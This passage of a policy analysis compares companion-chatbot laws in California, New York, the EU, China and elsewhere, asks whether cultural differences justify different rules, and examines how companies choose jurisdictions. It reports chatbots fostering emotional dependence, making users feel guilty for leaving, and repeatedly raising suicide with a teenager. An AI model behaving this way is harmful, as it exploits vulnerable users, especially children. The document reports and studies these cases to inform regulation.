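### California's risk assessments and audits

Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, a California law named after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. Most of it applies from July 1, 2027. It requires a provider to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and to take reasonable measures to reduce them (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The provider must consider physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. Emotional dependence is not on the list,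 so it counts only if it leads to one of these harms.

If children may use the chatbot, its long-term memory and push notifications must be off by default, and use must be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit covers children who chat in many short sessions, unlike China's two-hour reminder. But it applies to each company separately, so a teenager can continue on another company's app.

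California also requires providers to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward children. These include claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support and praising the child excessively. Much of this overlaps with New York's list, but a single reply could violate New York's law, whereas a California provider that had taken reasonable precautions would have a defense.

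Independent audits start by January 1, 2029 and recur every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers every specialist companion company for now, since even Zeta's reported revenue is only about a twentieth of the threshold. The audits would then apply to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits and given researchers access to anonymized results. Under the final version, the public sees only a high-level summary.

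Under the rule on suicide, a company that sees a credible and imminent threat may connect the child to a crisis helpline instead of alerting a parent. It must tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot. CalMatters simplified the rule when it reported that a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

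Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in the rules protecting children in the first half of 2027, unless another law provides similar protections. It deletes the 2025 rules on known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and California statutes normally take effect on January 1, but the law's own protections for children do not start until July.

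Fraser and colleagues, writing before either of the autumn laws, thought that no regime combined all three kinds of measure well. Adam's Law comes closer, with age checks and content blocks, limits on the relationship, and audits and lawsuits. New York's law has stronger limits on the relationship but leaves accountability to a single official. Fraser and colleagues would go further and impose a general duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They expect companies to demand precise rules instead, as happened when Britain turned a planned duty of care into a set of specific obligations. The complaints about the wording of New York's law suggest that they are right to expect this. Precise rules are easier to follow, but a company can comply with all of them and still find a new way to keep users attached.

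### Congress, the president and the courts

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Congress had not passed it, or any other law on companion chatbots, when New York acted a year later. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how large technology companies protect children who use chatbots, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification chatbot laws*.

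President Donald Trump has pressed states not to regulate AI. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a federal law that would override many of them but not states' child safety rules. A law on companions for adults would lack that exemption, which gives legislators another reason to focus on children. The order didn't stop New York's legislation on other AI risks. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, saying that New York had defeated Trump's attempt to block it. Bores later sponsored the ban on unsafe chatbot features.

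Courts may be a greater obstacle, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought that the state could require notices and restrict advertising to children, since the notices are factual and the state has a compelling interest in protecting children. Its constitutional analysis didn't cover the rules on what a chatbot may say about its feelings, and New York's law consists mostly of such rules. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of the Setzer family's case against Character.AI, the federal judge declined to rule that it does.

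### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no category for companion AI. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It usually is obvious on an app that advertises AI girlfriends, so the requirement may not apply to the products that cause the most concern.

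The Act's ban on manipulative systems, which has applied since February 2025, could affect companion AI more. It covers systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A regulator must also show that the system materially distorts people's behavior and that this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses humanlike features and emotional cues to foster attachment and addiction-like behavior, with a risk of suicide. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, far more than any penalty in the American or Chinese companion rules.

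*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that the Act still fits these products badly. Harm from a companion can build up slowly and without intent to deceive. The Act also defines vulnerability by membership in listed groups, but users can become vulnerable through the relationship itself. A prosperous, healthy 40-year-old who comes to rely on a companion after a year of nightly conversations doesn't obviously belong to any of those groups.

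Teo and colleagues also doubt that developers can remove humanlike qualities by design. People naturally attribute these qualities to machines, and a model trained on human language will sound human even if nobody intends it to. This is a fair objection to a total ban, but the British researchers were able to make the same model much warmer or colder, so developers control a good deal of the effect. Teo and colleagues see the problem as one of balance, since a companion with no human qualities would be useless.

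The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, applies to what users confess to companion AI. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and usually explicit consent for information about health or sex life. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and Italy's regulator has already used the law against Replika. Like Korean privacy law, it regulates what companies do with intimate messages but does little to address how attached users become.

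The proposed Digital Fairness Act might fill that gap. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 about manipulative interfaces and addictive design, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, so new duties are unlikely to bind companies before 2028. In November 2025 the European Parliament also passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

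Britain, which is outside the EU, has concentrated on illegal content. Its Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another or that search the web, but not chatbots that only talk to the user. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the change would matter in the worst cases. It is a block in the terms of Fraser and colleagues, and it would not affect a chatbot that keeps a teenager up all night with declarations of love.

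### The reasons lawmakers gave

Nearly every American explanation of these rules begins with children's deaths. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam Raine, six times as often as he did. When Governor Hochul signed New York's second law, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. She also said that minors would no longer have chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends.

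Many legislators also regret leaving social media alone for so long. Senator Steve Padilla, an author of both California laws, says in his office's *A Victory for Children* that the state wants to prevent a repeat of "the social media disaster". Kristen Gonzalez, the New York senator behind the ban on unsafe features, accused AI companies of profiting from children.

The official reasons included companies' exploitation of anthropomorphism. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes a warning in a 2024 OpenAI report that a humanlike voice could make users trust the model too much and rely on it emotionally. It also quotes a letter in which attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories listed anthropomorphization among "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's ability to choose freely. Neither passage claims that Americans are more inclined than other people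 to see a mind in a machine, and the published reasons for the New York and California laws cite no comparison with other countries.

Some of the reasons express a view of what relationships should be. "People deserve real care from real people," Gonzalez said in the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. This is a value judgment that would stand even if a study showed that artificial care did no harm. It resembles the Chinese concern for real relationships, although New York acts on it only for minors.

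The AI Act's preamble justifies the Act's notice to users by the risk of impersonation and deception, and its ban on manipulation by the need to protect people's autonomy. The preamble's only relevant mention of cultural differences is in its reasons for restricting systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, one of which is that the way people express emotions varies considerably between cultures. That reason concerns the risk that machines will misread people, rather than people's tendency to attribute human qualities to machines.

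## Whether cultural differences justify different rules

A government can defend rules on companion AI that differ from other countries' rules in two ways. It can argue that its people respond to these products differently, so a rule made for another population would protect them too much or too little. It can also argue that its people have their own idea of a good relationship and are entitled to write it into law, even if companion AI harms them no more than it harms anyone else.

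The argument from different responses depends on four claims:

- Populations differ in how they see companion AI.
- Those differences change how much people gain or lose from it.
- They are large enough to matter beside the differences inside each country.
- The rules follow them, so that the law is stricter or looser where the evidence calls for it.

The argument from values needs none of these.

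### Differences between and within countries

Populations seem to differ in at least some ways. Chinese adults were more enthusiastic about chatbots than Americans, and Indonesians and Brazilians found the same chatbot more humanlike than Germans and Japanese did. Differences in how people tend to answer questions may account for part of this, but the larger gaps are hard to explain that way.

A country's rank also changes with the question. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, British users were the most positive of the seven Western nationalities about using AI for emotional support. But in a YouGov survey on AI romance reported by Agence France-Presse, only 9% of Britons thought AI companions would improve connection and sexual wellbeing, the lowest share of six populations. The others were Germany (15%), the United States (20%), Japan (24%), Hong Kong (34%) and Indonesia (50%). The results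 could both be right, since the YouGov question covered sex dolls as well as chatbots. But companion AI includes both emotional support and simulated romance, so a legislator can't infer a country's overall attitude to it from either survey. Global surveys often have too few respondents per country to help. One by the Collective Intelligence Project covered about 1,058 people in 70 countries, or about 15 per country.

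Differences within countries are much larger than differences between them. *From Chatbots to Confidants* used a statistical model to separate the effect of country from those of age, social status, religion and other characteristics. Country accounted for 4.2% of the variation in how beneficial users found AI support, 5.0% in their use of it and attitude toward using it, and 6.1% in trust and privacy. Being over 65 lowered all three scores more than any other characteristic did. Religious people were more positive than nonreligious people, but Christians and Muslims differed little, which gives little support to the idea that regions need different laws because of their religious traditions.

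These percentages cover only people who already used AI for emotional support. The share of people who did so varied much more, from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 49% in Spain and 59% in Britain, so the model misses a big national difference in exposure. The adoption figures probably exaggerate this difference, however, because the British participants were younger and better educated and the researchers didn't adjust for that.

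In the American part of their research, with 628 people, Anthis and colleagues found that companionship behavior made women like and trust chatbots less, while men showed no significant change. The four nationalities in their larger experiment didn't differ significantly in these reactions. Anthis and colleagues recommend reporting results by group, because an average can hide opposite reactions.

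Variation inside a country doesn't rule out a national policy. Norwegians vary a lot in how much vitamin D they get, and Norway could still reasonably add it to more foods than Spain does. But a chatbot provider can respond to individuals in a way a food manufacturer can't, because it can see how long someone chats, at what hours and about what, and can often estimate the person's age.

Some of the traits that matter most are hard to observe. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes research by Heng and Zhang that links problematic use to a fear of abandonment. A law requiring providers to test for this fear would make them collect very private information, but nationality is a poor substitute for the test.

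### The sign problem

Even if a survey established that people in one country see chatbots as more human than people in another do, legislators still couldn't tell from this which country needs stricter rules. People who feel that a chatbot understands them may find it harder to leave, which is a reason to protect them. They may also get more comfort from it, which is a reason for looser rules, since restrictions would take more away from them.

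In a hypothetical Country A, a companion app gives the average user 10 points of benefit, and serious harm to a few users averages 5 points across all users. A proposed rule would halve the harm but also remove 30% of the benefit, for instance by making the companion colder. Because the rule would prevent 2.5 points of harm per user but take away 3 points of benefit, Country A should reject it.

In Country B, people anthropomorphize chatbots more and the average benefit is 15 points, so the same rule would cost 4.5. If the average harm in Country B is 10 points, the rule saves 5 and the country should adopt it. If the harm is only 6 points, the rule saves 3 and the country should reject it by a wider margin than Country A did. In general, a rule is worth adopting if

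harm ÷ benefit > share of benefit lost ÷ share of harm prevented

The right-hand side is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The ratio of harm to benefit is 0.5 in Country A and either 0.67 or 0.4 in Country B. Anthropomorphism probably raises both harm and benefit, so the decision depends on which rises faster. The number of users cancels out, so it doesn't change the right decision unless the rule has large fixed costs. But a country with four times as many users has four times as much at stake, which is a reason to act sooner.

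Studies link companion AI to both dependence and benefits. In the survey of Chinese users, those who saw their companion as more human were more dependent on it, while in the Replika trial those who saw it as more human said it had helped them more. Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, describes a 2025 study of Chinese users in which people who used companions more often were less lonely and felt better. They also became more dependent, but this did not cancel out the benefits.

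Researchers disagree more about how to respond to cultural differences than about the data. Anthis and colleagues think that groups with more emotional trust in chatbots need careful monitoring, because they may reveal more about themselves and become easier targets for manipulative advertising. By this reasoning, the higher trust they found in India and Nigeria is a cause for concern. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues see room for more humanlike features in low-risk settings, though they also warn that some populations may be especially susceptible.

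The exploratory results for Brazil and Japan raise the same problem. If Brazilians do like and trust humanlike chatbots more, a Brazilian regulator could treat that as a danger or as a preference to respect. If humanlike features put Japanese users off, banning those features would deprive them of little, but it would also achieve little, since people who dislike a product tend to stop using it.

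Some safeguards avoid the sign problem because they remove almost none of the benefit to users. A chatbot that stops promptly when someone says goodbye is just as comforting as one that makes the person feel guilty for leaving, so a rule requiring chatbots to stop promptly is worth adopting almost anywhere, however people there feel about machines. The same is probably true of referring suicidal users to a helpline, although false alarms annoy people. Cultural evidence matters more for rules that limit a chatbot's warmth or memory, since these remove part of what users value.

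Cultural differences could also matter for how a rule is introduced. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) treats changes to an AI companion as a risk in themselves, with effects that may vary with the user and the kind of disruption. A country where more people are already attached to AI companions might sensibly adopt the same rule as its neighbors but give users longer to adjust.

To learn whether cultural differences call for stricter or looser rules, researchers would have to test the safeguards directly. They could randomly assign existing users in several countries to a companion with, say, a shorter memory, and measure both dependence and comfort over some months.

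### How the rules compare with the surveys

If lawmakers had fitted their rules to local attitudes, the table below should show some pattern. It includes only rules that protect adults, because nearly all the surveys questioned adults.

| Place | How people responded to chatbots | Main rules for adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | More favorable than Americans and Japanese | Ban on inducing dependence, time reminders, emergency contacts |
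| Japan | Expected to enjoy chatbots more than Americans did, but no more approving of other people's bonds with them | Soft law |
| South Korea | Found GPT-4o less humanlike than people in six other countries did; little other data | Notices and labels |
| United States | Less favorable than Chinese; more positive about emotional support than continental Europeans | Notices and crisis referrals in some states |
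| European Union | Large differences between member states | Notices and a ban on seriously harmful manipulation |

Neither people's tendency to see machines as human nor their expectation of enjoying chatbots explains the strictness of the rules in both China and Japan. If a stronger tendency to see machines as human led to stricter rules, China would fit, but Japan would have stricter rules than the United States, since the Japanese scored higher than Americans on anthropomorphizing technology. If expecting to enjoy chatbots led to more lenient rules, Japan would fit, but China would have some of the lightest rules. A different survey might make either explanation fit, but depending on the choice of survey is a weakness.

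Rules also differ sharply between places whose people can't be very different. Connecticut sets an especially strict test for AI companions offered to minors, while the companion law in neighboring Rhode Island has no special rules for minors. Conversely, Spain and Germany are both under the EU AI Act, although the share of people using AI for emotional support was more than twice as high in the Spanish sample as in the German one.

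Lawmakers don't necessarily regulate more when people want them to. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% of Americans thought federal AI regulation wouldn't go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, with the rest unsure. Congress has passed no law on companion AI. The rules for American adults are light even though some of them do seem to get attached. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 43% of American adults who use AI companions agree that AI understands them as a person.

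A defender of cultural adaptation can accept all this and still argue that legislators should use the evidence, even if they have ignored it so far. This is a fair reply for researchers who want better rules in the future, but it doesn't help a government or company that defends an existing difference in the law by saying that it suits the local culture.

### What explains the rules better

Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, attributes the differences between Chinese and American rules to different assumptions about users. Xin compared China's draft with the 2025 laws of New York and California on the principles of transparency, avoiding harm, privacy, safety and accountability. In Xin's account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and the user as a rational person who can decide how close to get to it.

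The Chinese draft treated users as people with families and friends, and chatbots as something that could damage those relationships. Xin sees this as the state taking responsibility for harms that American law leaves individuals to bear alone, but acknowledges that people disagree about values, which makes it hard to align AI with human values.

Culture matters a good deal in this account, through a society's view of individuals and the state rather than its tendency to see minds in machines. A society could regulate companion AI strictly for Xin's reasons even if all its members thought chatbots were no more conscious than calculators.

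The contrast may make American law look more principled than it is. Xin's history of the California law shows that its sponsor first wanted something closer to the Chinese approach. The January 2025 version would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or otherwise encouraging them to use the product more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause. They also dropped independent audits after opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and technology lobbyists. So the final law relies on users' choices partly because opponents of stricter rules won.

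Xin adds that American courts make it risky to regulate how software works. In 1999, for example, an appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech, although it later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. A 2024 Supreme Court opinion treated the way platforms select and arrange posts as protected editorial judgment. China's regulators don't face a comparable obstacle.

Rules in both the United States and China have since changed. California and New York now restrict flattery and claims of emotion toward minors, and California will require audits. The final Chinese Measures dropped several duties that were in the draft. Xin's contrast therefore describes the rules for adults better than those for minors.

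Political systems explain some of the remaining differences in the rules. China's internet regulator turned a draft into binding national rules in under four months, and the largest companies withdrew features before anyone fined them. But the power to regulate doesn't determine how a government will use it. The same regulator dropped duties that would have burdened the industry, and Krikke says Chinese policymakers call their approach "controlled acceleration". Japan and South Korea, which have elected governments, chose lighter rules largely to help their own AI industries grow.

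Tragedies best explain when the laws appeared and whom they protect. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine came shortly before the American laws, which focus on suicide and children. Chinese policymakers also discussed Setzer's death. Krikke mentions a 75-year-old Chinese man who asked his wife for a divorce after becoming attached to an AI-generated avatar, a case that fits China's concern with adults and their real relationships. But tragedies don't always lead to new laws. Neither Belgium nor the EU adopted a companion law after the Belgian father's death in 2023, and the scandal over Iruda in South Korea ended with a penalty under privacy law.

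Demographic policy explains the least. China, Japan and South Korea all have low birth rates and aging populations, but their rules are very different. If fear of childlessness drove regulation, South Korea, with one of the lowest birth rates in the world, would be likely to have strict rules. China lets adults have virtual partners. Aging may even have loosened China's rules for older people, since the final Measures encourage companionship for them and dropped the draft's ban on simulated relatives. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026), China has 323 million people aged 60 and over, more than half of them without children at home.

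This ranking is a judgment, not a statistical finding, because there are only five places to compare and several explanations could all be partly true.

### A people's own idea of good relationships

Countries often make different laws about intimate or moral matters, such as gambling, prostitution and surrogacy, without claiming that their citizens have different psychologies. Few people think a country needs a scientific study of its population before making these laws.

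European law has allowed a country to set stricter rules than its neighbors because of its own values. In 1994 the authorities in Bonn banned a laser game in which players simulated killing one another, although the equipment came from a British company and such games were legal in Britain. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that Germany could ban the game to protect human dignity, even if other member states had a different idea of how to protect it. The ban had to be a proportionate response to a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. By the same reasoning, a country might ban virtual spouses without proving that its people are especially likely to become dependent on them, but it would have to explain why a milder rule was not enough.

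How far cultural differences justify different rules depends partly on whether a companion is treated as a relationship or a product. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarizes a proposal for each approach. Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, thinks regulators should learn from family law, which already intervenes in relationships to address abuse, neglect and unequal power. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem wants courts to treat chatbots as products, so that injured users could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. Neither proposal is about culture, but the choice between them affects how natural it seems for rules to differ. Family law varies widely between countries, while a toaster that electrocutes people is defective everywhere. Companions raise both kinds of question, since reliably recognizing a suicidal message is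 a matter of product safety, while whether an adult may have a virtual husband is closer to family law.

One objection is that the values may not differ much between cultures. Lawmakers in New York and regulators in China both prefer human company to artificial company, and disagree mainly about whether the state may act on that preference when the user is an adult.

It is also unclear whose values a national rule expresses. In the YouGov survey, young adults were about twice as likely as people aged 55 and over to think AI companions would make people happier. In Japan, more than a third of younger adults believed an AI doll could provide a sense of love, and fewer disagreed. A rule made in the name of a nation's values may in practice express the values of its older citizens. The best reply is that this is true of many laws, and that legislatures can change them as opinion changes. That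 reply is weaker in China than in a democracy, because the Chinese public could comment on the draft rules but can't vote out the government that wrote them.

Cultural values can help a country decide whether adults may have virtual partners, but they don't justify letting an app encourage someone's suicide, and no government defends allowing that.

### Culturally adapted rules or one duty of care

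Schimmelpfennig and colleagues are right that most research on humanlike AI concerns Western populations, and that a global rule based on it would be untested on most of the world's users. They propose rules that consider what the chatbot is for and what it can do, as well as who is using it, rather than a separate rule for each nationality.

But the experiments can't show how different the rules should be. The researchers acknowledge that the conversations were about everyday matters such as food, not emotional crises or romance. They also instructed the chatbot not to deceive people, and in the first experiment it couldn't claim to be human or to have emotions. Laws such as New York's restrict exactly these claims, along with relationships that last for months. The results are a good reason to test safeguards in many countries before assuming they work the same everywhere.

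Fraser and colleagues would start from the provider's power instead of the user's culture. They argue for a general duty of care, which would require companies to act in users' best interests, because companies profit from users' reliance while families and public services bear much of the cost when it goes wrong, as with pollution. They also reject the idea that vulnerability belongs to fixed groups, since almost anyone can become vulnerable after a bereavement or during an illness.

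The duty would exist alongside specific rules, such as one on suicide referrals, and a company couldn't meet it just by following those rules. Regulators and companies would keep developing guidance on what it requires. Courts would limit the duty using established concepts such as reasonableness and unconscionability, which bars people from exploiting another person's special weakness.

A single duty could still lead to different conduct in different countries. Suppose a company's records showed that a certain persona led many Brazilians to chat through the night, while most Japanese users soon abandoned it. Reasonable care would then require more of the company in Brazil, and the Brazilian legislature would not have to guess in advance how Brazilians feel about machines. Companies would be responsible for finding out about cultural differences, and they have much better data than any survey.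 But they would also have a reason not to look too closely, so a regulator would need access to their records.

A duty to act in users' "best interests" would still leave room for cultural disagreement about what those interests are. A Chinese judge and a Dutch one might well disagree about whether a lonely widower is better served by a companion that cheers him up every evening or one that keeps telling him to call his sister. Fraser and colleagues leave a full theory of the duty to later work, and the regimes they studied are all from wealthy countries. A duty that depends on lawsuits would also protect people badly where suing a foreign technology company is slow or unaffordable. The duty seems a better basis for regulation than national stereotypes, but its results would still vary between countries.

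China's ban on inducing dependence has a reasonable aim, but such a broad standard is hard to apply. Just Security approves of treating dependence as a risk at every age and of assessing products before launch, but points out that the safety assessment has no separate category for dependence. Regulators would have to infer it from signs such as time spent on the service. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to the app Maoxiang, whose July 15 privacy policy still said only that it "may" verify ages. Maoxiang's mode for minors could depend on users identifying themselves as minors. Smaller apps kept running, so users who lost a companion on a large platform could move to one that regulators watch less closely.

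Just Security recommends that the United States regulate dependence at the federal level too, but without copying the Chinese system, because the two countries' politics, institutions and speech laws differ so much. None of these reasons concerns how readily Chinese or American people see a chatbot as human.

### Children, minorities and migrants

The newest rules for children are more alike than the rules for adults. China, New York and California all restrict simulated intimacy with minors, though Japan and South Korea have nothing similar in their AI laws. There is very little evidence on whether children in different countries respond differently to companions, and no obvious reason to protect children less because adults in their country enjoy chatbots.

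Cultural differences better justify different rules about who makes decisions for a child. China's ban applies even if the parents consent. California lets parents change the limits on time and memory, and the European Parliament's non-binding resolution would let parents give consent once a child is 13. Societies disagree about how much authority parents should have, and not only over companion AI.

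Strict rules also have drawbacks for children. Just Security cites a 2026 study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and about 92% of those users said it was helpful. That doesn't show whether they got better, but some of them may have had nobody else to ask. Maoxiang's mode for minors limits them to four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. A lonely child won't find much company there, and some children will borrow an adult's phone number to get around the restriction.

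A rule that a government bases on the national average can suit minorities poorly. Students of East Asian descent at a Canadian university were less opposed to bonds with chatbots than students of European descent, but Canada couldn't reasonably give the two groups different chatbots. Doing so would be discrimination, and it would often misjudge individuals, since many students in each group would be closer to the other group's average than to their own.

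Rules that express national values can be hardest on people who can't easily live by them. Some of the Chinese users who lost companions in July had modeled them on dead relatives or partners, according to Just Security. A housebound woman, or a gay man in a town where it is dangerous to date, may also have fewer alternatives than the legislators who think everyone should prefer human company. New York's approach, which lets adults use otherwise banned features after an age check, respects such people more than a complete ban would. But it excludes those who are too worried about their privacy to take the check.

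The case of migrants shows that national rules are not justified mainly by how well they fit people's psychology. A student who moves from Shanghai to New York comes under New York's law on arrival, even though the student's view of chatbots has not changed. Hardly anyone would suggest that the Chinese rules should still apply. People accept the change of rules because a state has authority over what happens in its territory, just as they accept that visitors must obey the local drinking age.

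Companies could tailor some features to their users without any change in the law. A chatbot can use formal Japanese with a Japanese speaker in Los Angeles, for instance. But if companies could also vary safeguards by a customer's language or origin, they would be tempted to give the least protection to the groups that spend the most.

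## How companies choose jurisdictions, and what limits the choice

If companies could choose whose rules they followed, it would hardly matter how well each country had fitted its rules to its own people. But laws on companion AI usually apply according to where the user is, so Krikke's claim in Asia Times that cross-border services "can easily relocate to avoid strict rules" is mostly wrong. Krikke's other point, that a chatbot banned in one place can still be downloaded in another, is harder to dismiss, because a law can cover a foreign company that nobody is able to punish.

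### The three-step model

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, model the contest between governments and technology companies in three steps. A government first decides whether to regulate a product that it thinks harms its citizens, usually starting with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police, inspectors and local knowledge. Companies then either comply with the rule or evade it by moving an activity to a country with lighter rules, while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The game can end with no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market.

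Laws are easier to evade with digital services than with physical goods, since there is no factory to seize and nothing for customs to stop. Online casinos have long served countries where gambling is illegal. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on a fair-use defense, and also offered Google Books in Europe, where scanning the same books could have infringed copyright.

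Lancieri and colleagues still think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. American and European authorities now prosecute price-fixing deals made abroad if they raise prices at home. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed a law in 2018 that covers American companies' data wherever they keep it.

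Governments also compete for companies. A country with light rules gains jobs and tax revenue, while people elsewhere bear some of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as an example. Under EU privacy law, a company with its European headquarters in Dublin answers mainly to the Irish regulator, even if the complaint comes from Germany. In a shorter article on the model, they write that technology companies have captured that regulator. The regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, so the capture can't be complete, but this arrangement gives companies a reason to choose a headquarters based on its regulator.

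### Moving, launching elsewhere and breaking the law

A company that dislikes a rule can move to another country, or stay where it is and launch first or only in places with lighter rules. It can also serve users in the strict country from abroad and ignore the law, though this is not really jurisdiction shopping, since the company is breaking rules that apply to it.

A destination rule applies based on where the user is, which removes most of a company's reason to move. If a company in Seoul offers an app that breaks New York's ban on humanlike features for minors, it would still be breaking the law after moving to Singapore, because a teenager using the app in Buffalo is still in New York. The same is true of physical goods. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped pens, and the US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023 although nearly all the pork sold there comes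 from other states. A farmer who sells pork in California can't avoid the ban by moving from Iowa to Nebraska.

Under a destination rule, a company can still legally launch elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues report that both Apple and Meta held back AI releases in Europe, with Meta blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. Users lose something from such a delay, but a company that stays out of a market until it can comply is respecting the rule.

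The destination rule also doesn't stop a company from serving users illegally. Someone still has to enforce it, and the company may have no office, staff or bank account in the country.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some scholars see the EU AI Act's application to companies outside the EU as an attempt to stop them from avoiding its rules by relocating, and argues that similar ways to avoid the rules remain. Lancieri and colleagues identify one in copyright. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. Companies therefore have a reason to train their models elsewhere.

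Companion AI companies can also try to avoid a law by changing their product's legal category, which is easier and costs much less than moving to Singapore. A company could present a virtual boyfriend as interactive fiction or a language tutor and argue that the companion law doesn't cover it. A destination rule does not prevent this.

### Whose users each law protects

How far a company can choose which laws apply to it depends on whether those laws cover foreign companies that serve local users and whether they protect the foreign users of local companies.

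| Law | Foreign company, local users | Local company, foreign users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's Interim Measures | Disputed | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Generally not covered |
| EU data protection law | Covered | Covered |
| California and New York companion laws | Covered | Generally not covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Covered if the conduct affects Korean users or the Korean market | Unclear |
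| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Little practical effect, since it has no penalties | Little practical effect |

China's rules protect the public inside China. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports this scope from the regulator's news release. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* concluded that the draft didn't cover products aimed at overseas users, and the final version has the same territorial wording. These rules therefore don't stop a Chinese company from selling teenagers abroad a virtual girlfriend that it may not offer to teenagers in Shanghai.

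Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures apply to foreign companies that serve users in China. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 pointed out that the draft didn't restrict who the provider could be, so its wording could cover a service supplied from abroad. The final text, in the translation by シティユーワ法律事務所, has no such restriction either. Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures probably don't extend to offshore providers, because the text doesn't mention them, whereas the 2023 rules on generative AI expressly do.

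The main scope clause of the 2023 rules also refers to services offered to the public inside China, and a separate article requires the regulator to have noncompliant foreign services blocked. Latham & Watkins also stresses that the Measures add to the older rules without replacing them. Because companion chatbots are generative AI, China can act against a foreign companion app under those rules whichever reading is right. The disagreement matters mainly for duties that only the Measures impose, such as asking users for an emergency contact.

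The EU's laws reach furthest. The AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they put a system on the EU market or if people use the system's output in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. It also protects all users of companies established in the EU, including users in Japan or Brazil.

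A European companion company could therefore gain something by relocating. It would still owe Europeans the same protection, but would no longer owe it to everyone else. This incentive is limited, because most of the well-known companion companies were never based in Europe.

California's 2025 law defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. State consumer laws normally apply in the same way, according to where the user is. A court must also find that the company has enough connection with the state, and selling subscriptions to its residents usually suffices. South Korea's Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and requires large foreign companies to appoint an agent in Korea.

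Japan's privacy law matters more than its AI Promotion Act. The privacy law applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan to provide them with services, and the privacy regulator issued OpenAI a warning under it in 2023.

Zeta, the Korean companion app that earns most of its money in Japan, has little to gain from moving, because destination rules depend on where users live. Its Japanese users would have the same weak protection if the company were in Singapore or California. Destination rules don't encourage companies to move to lenient countries, but users in those countries still have less protection. Under these rules, each government is responsible for its own residents, so Japan could tighten its rules without waiting for Korea, and removal from the Japanese app stores would be a serious threat to Zeta.

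### When ignoring a rule pays

A company that looked only at money would ignore a rule if the expected cost of enforcement were lower than the cost of complying:

p(R + F) < C + L

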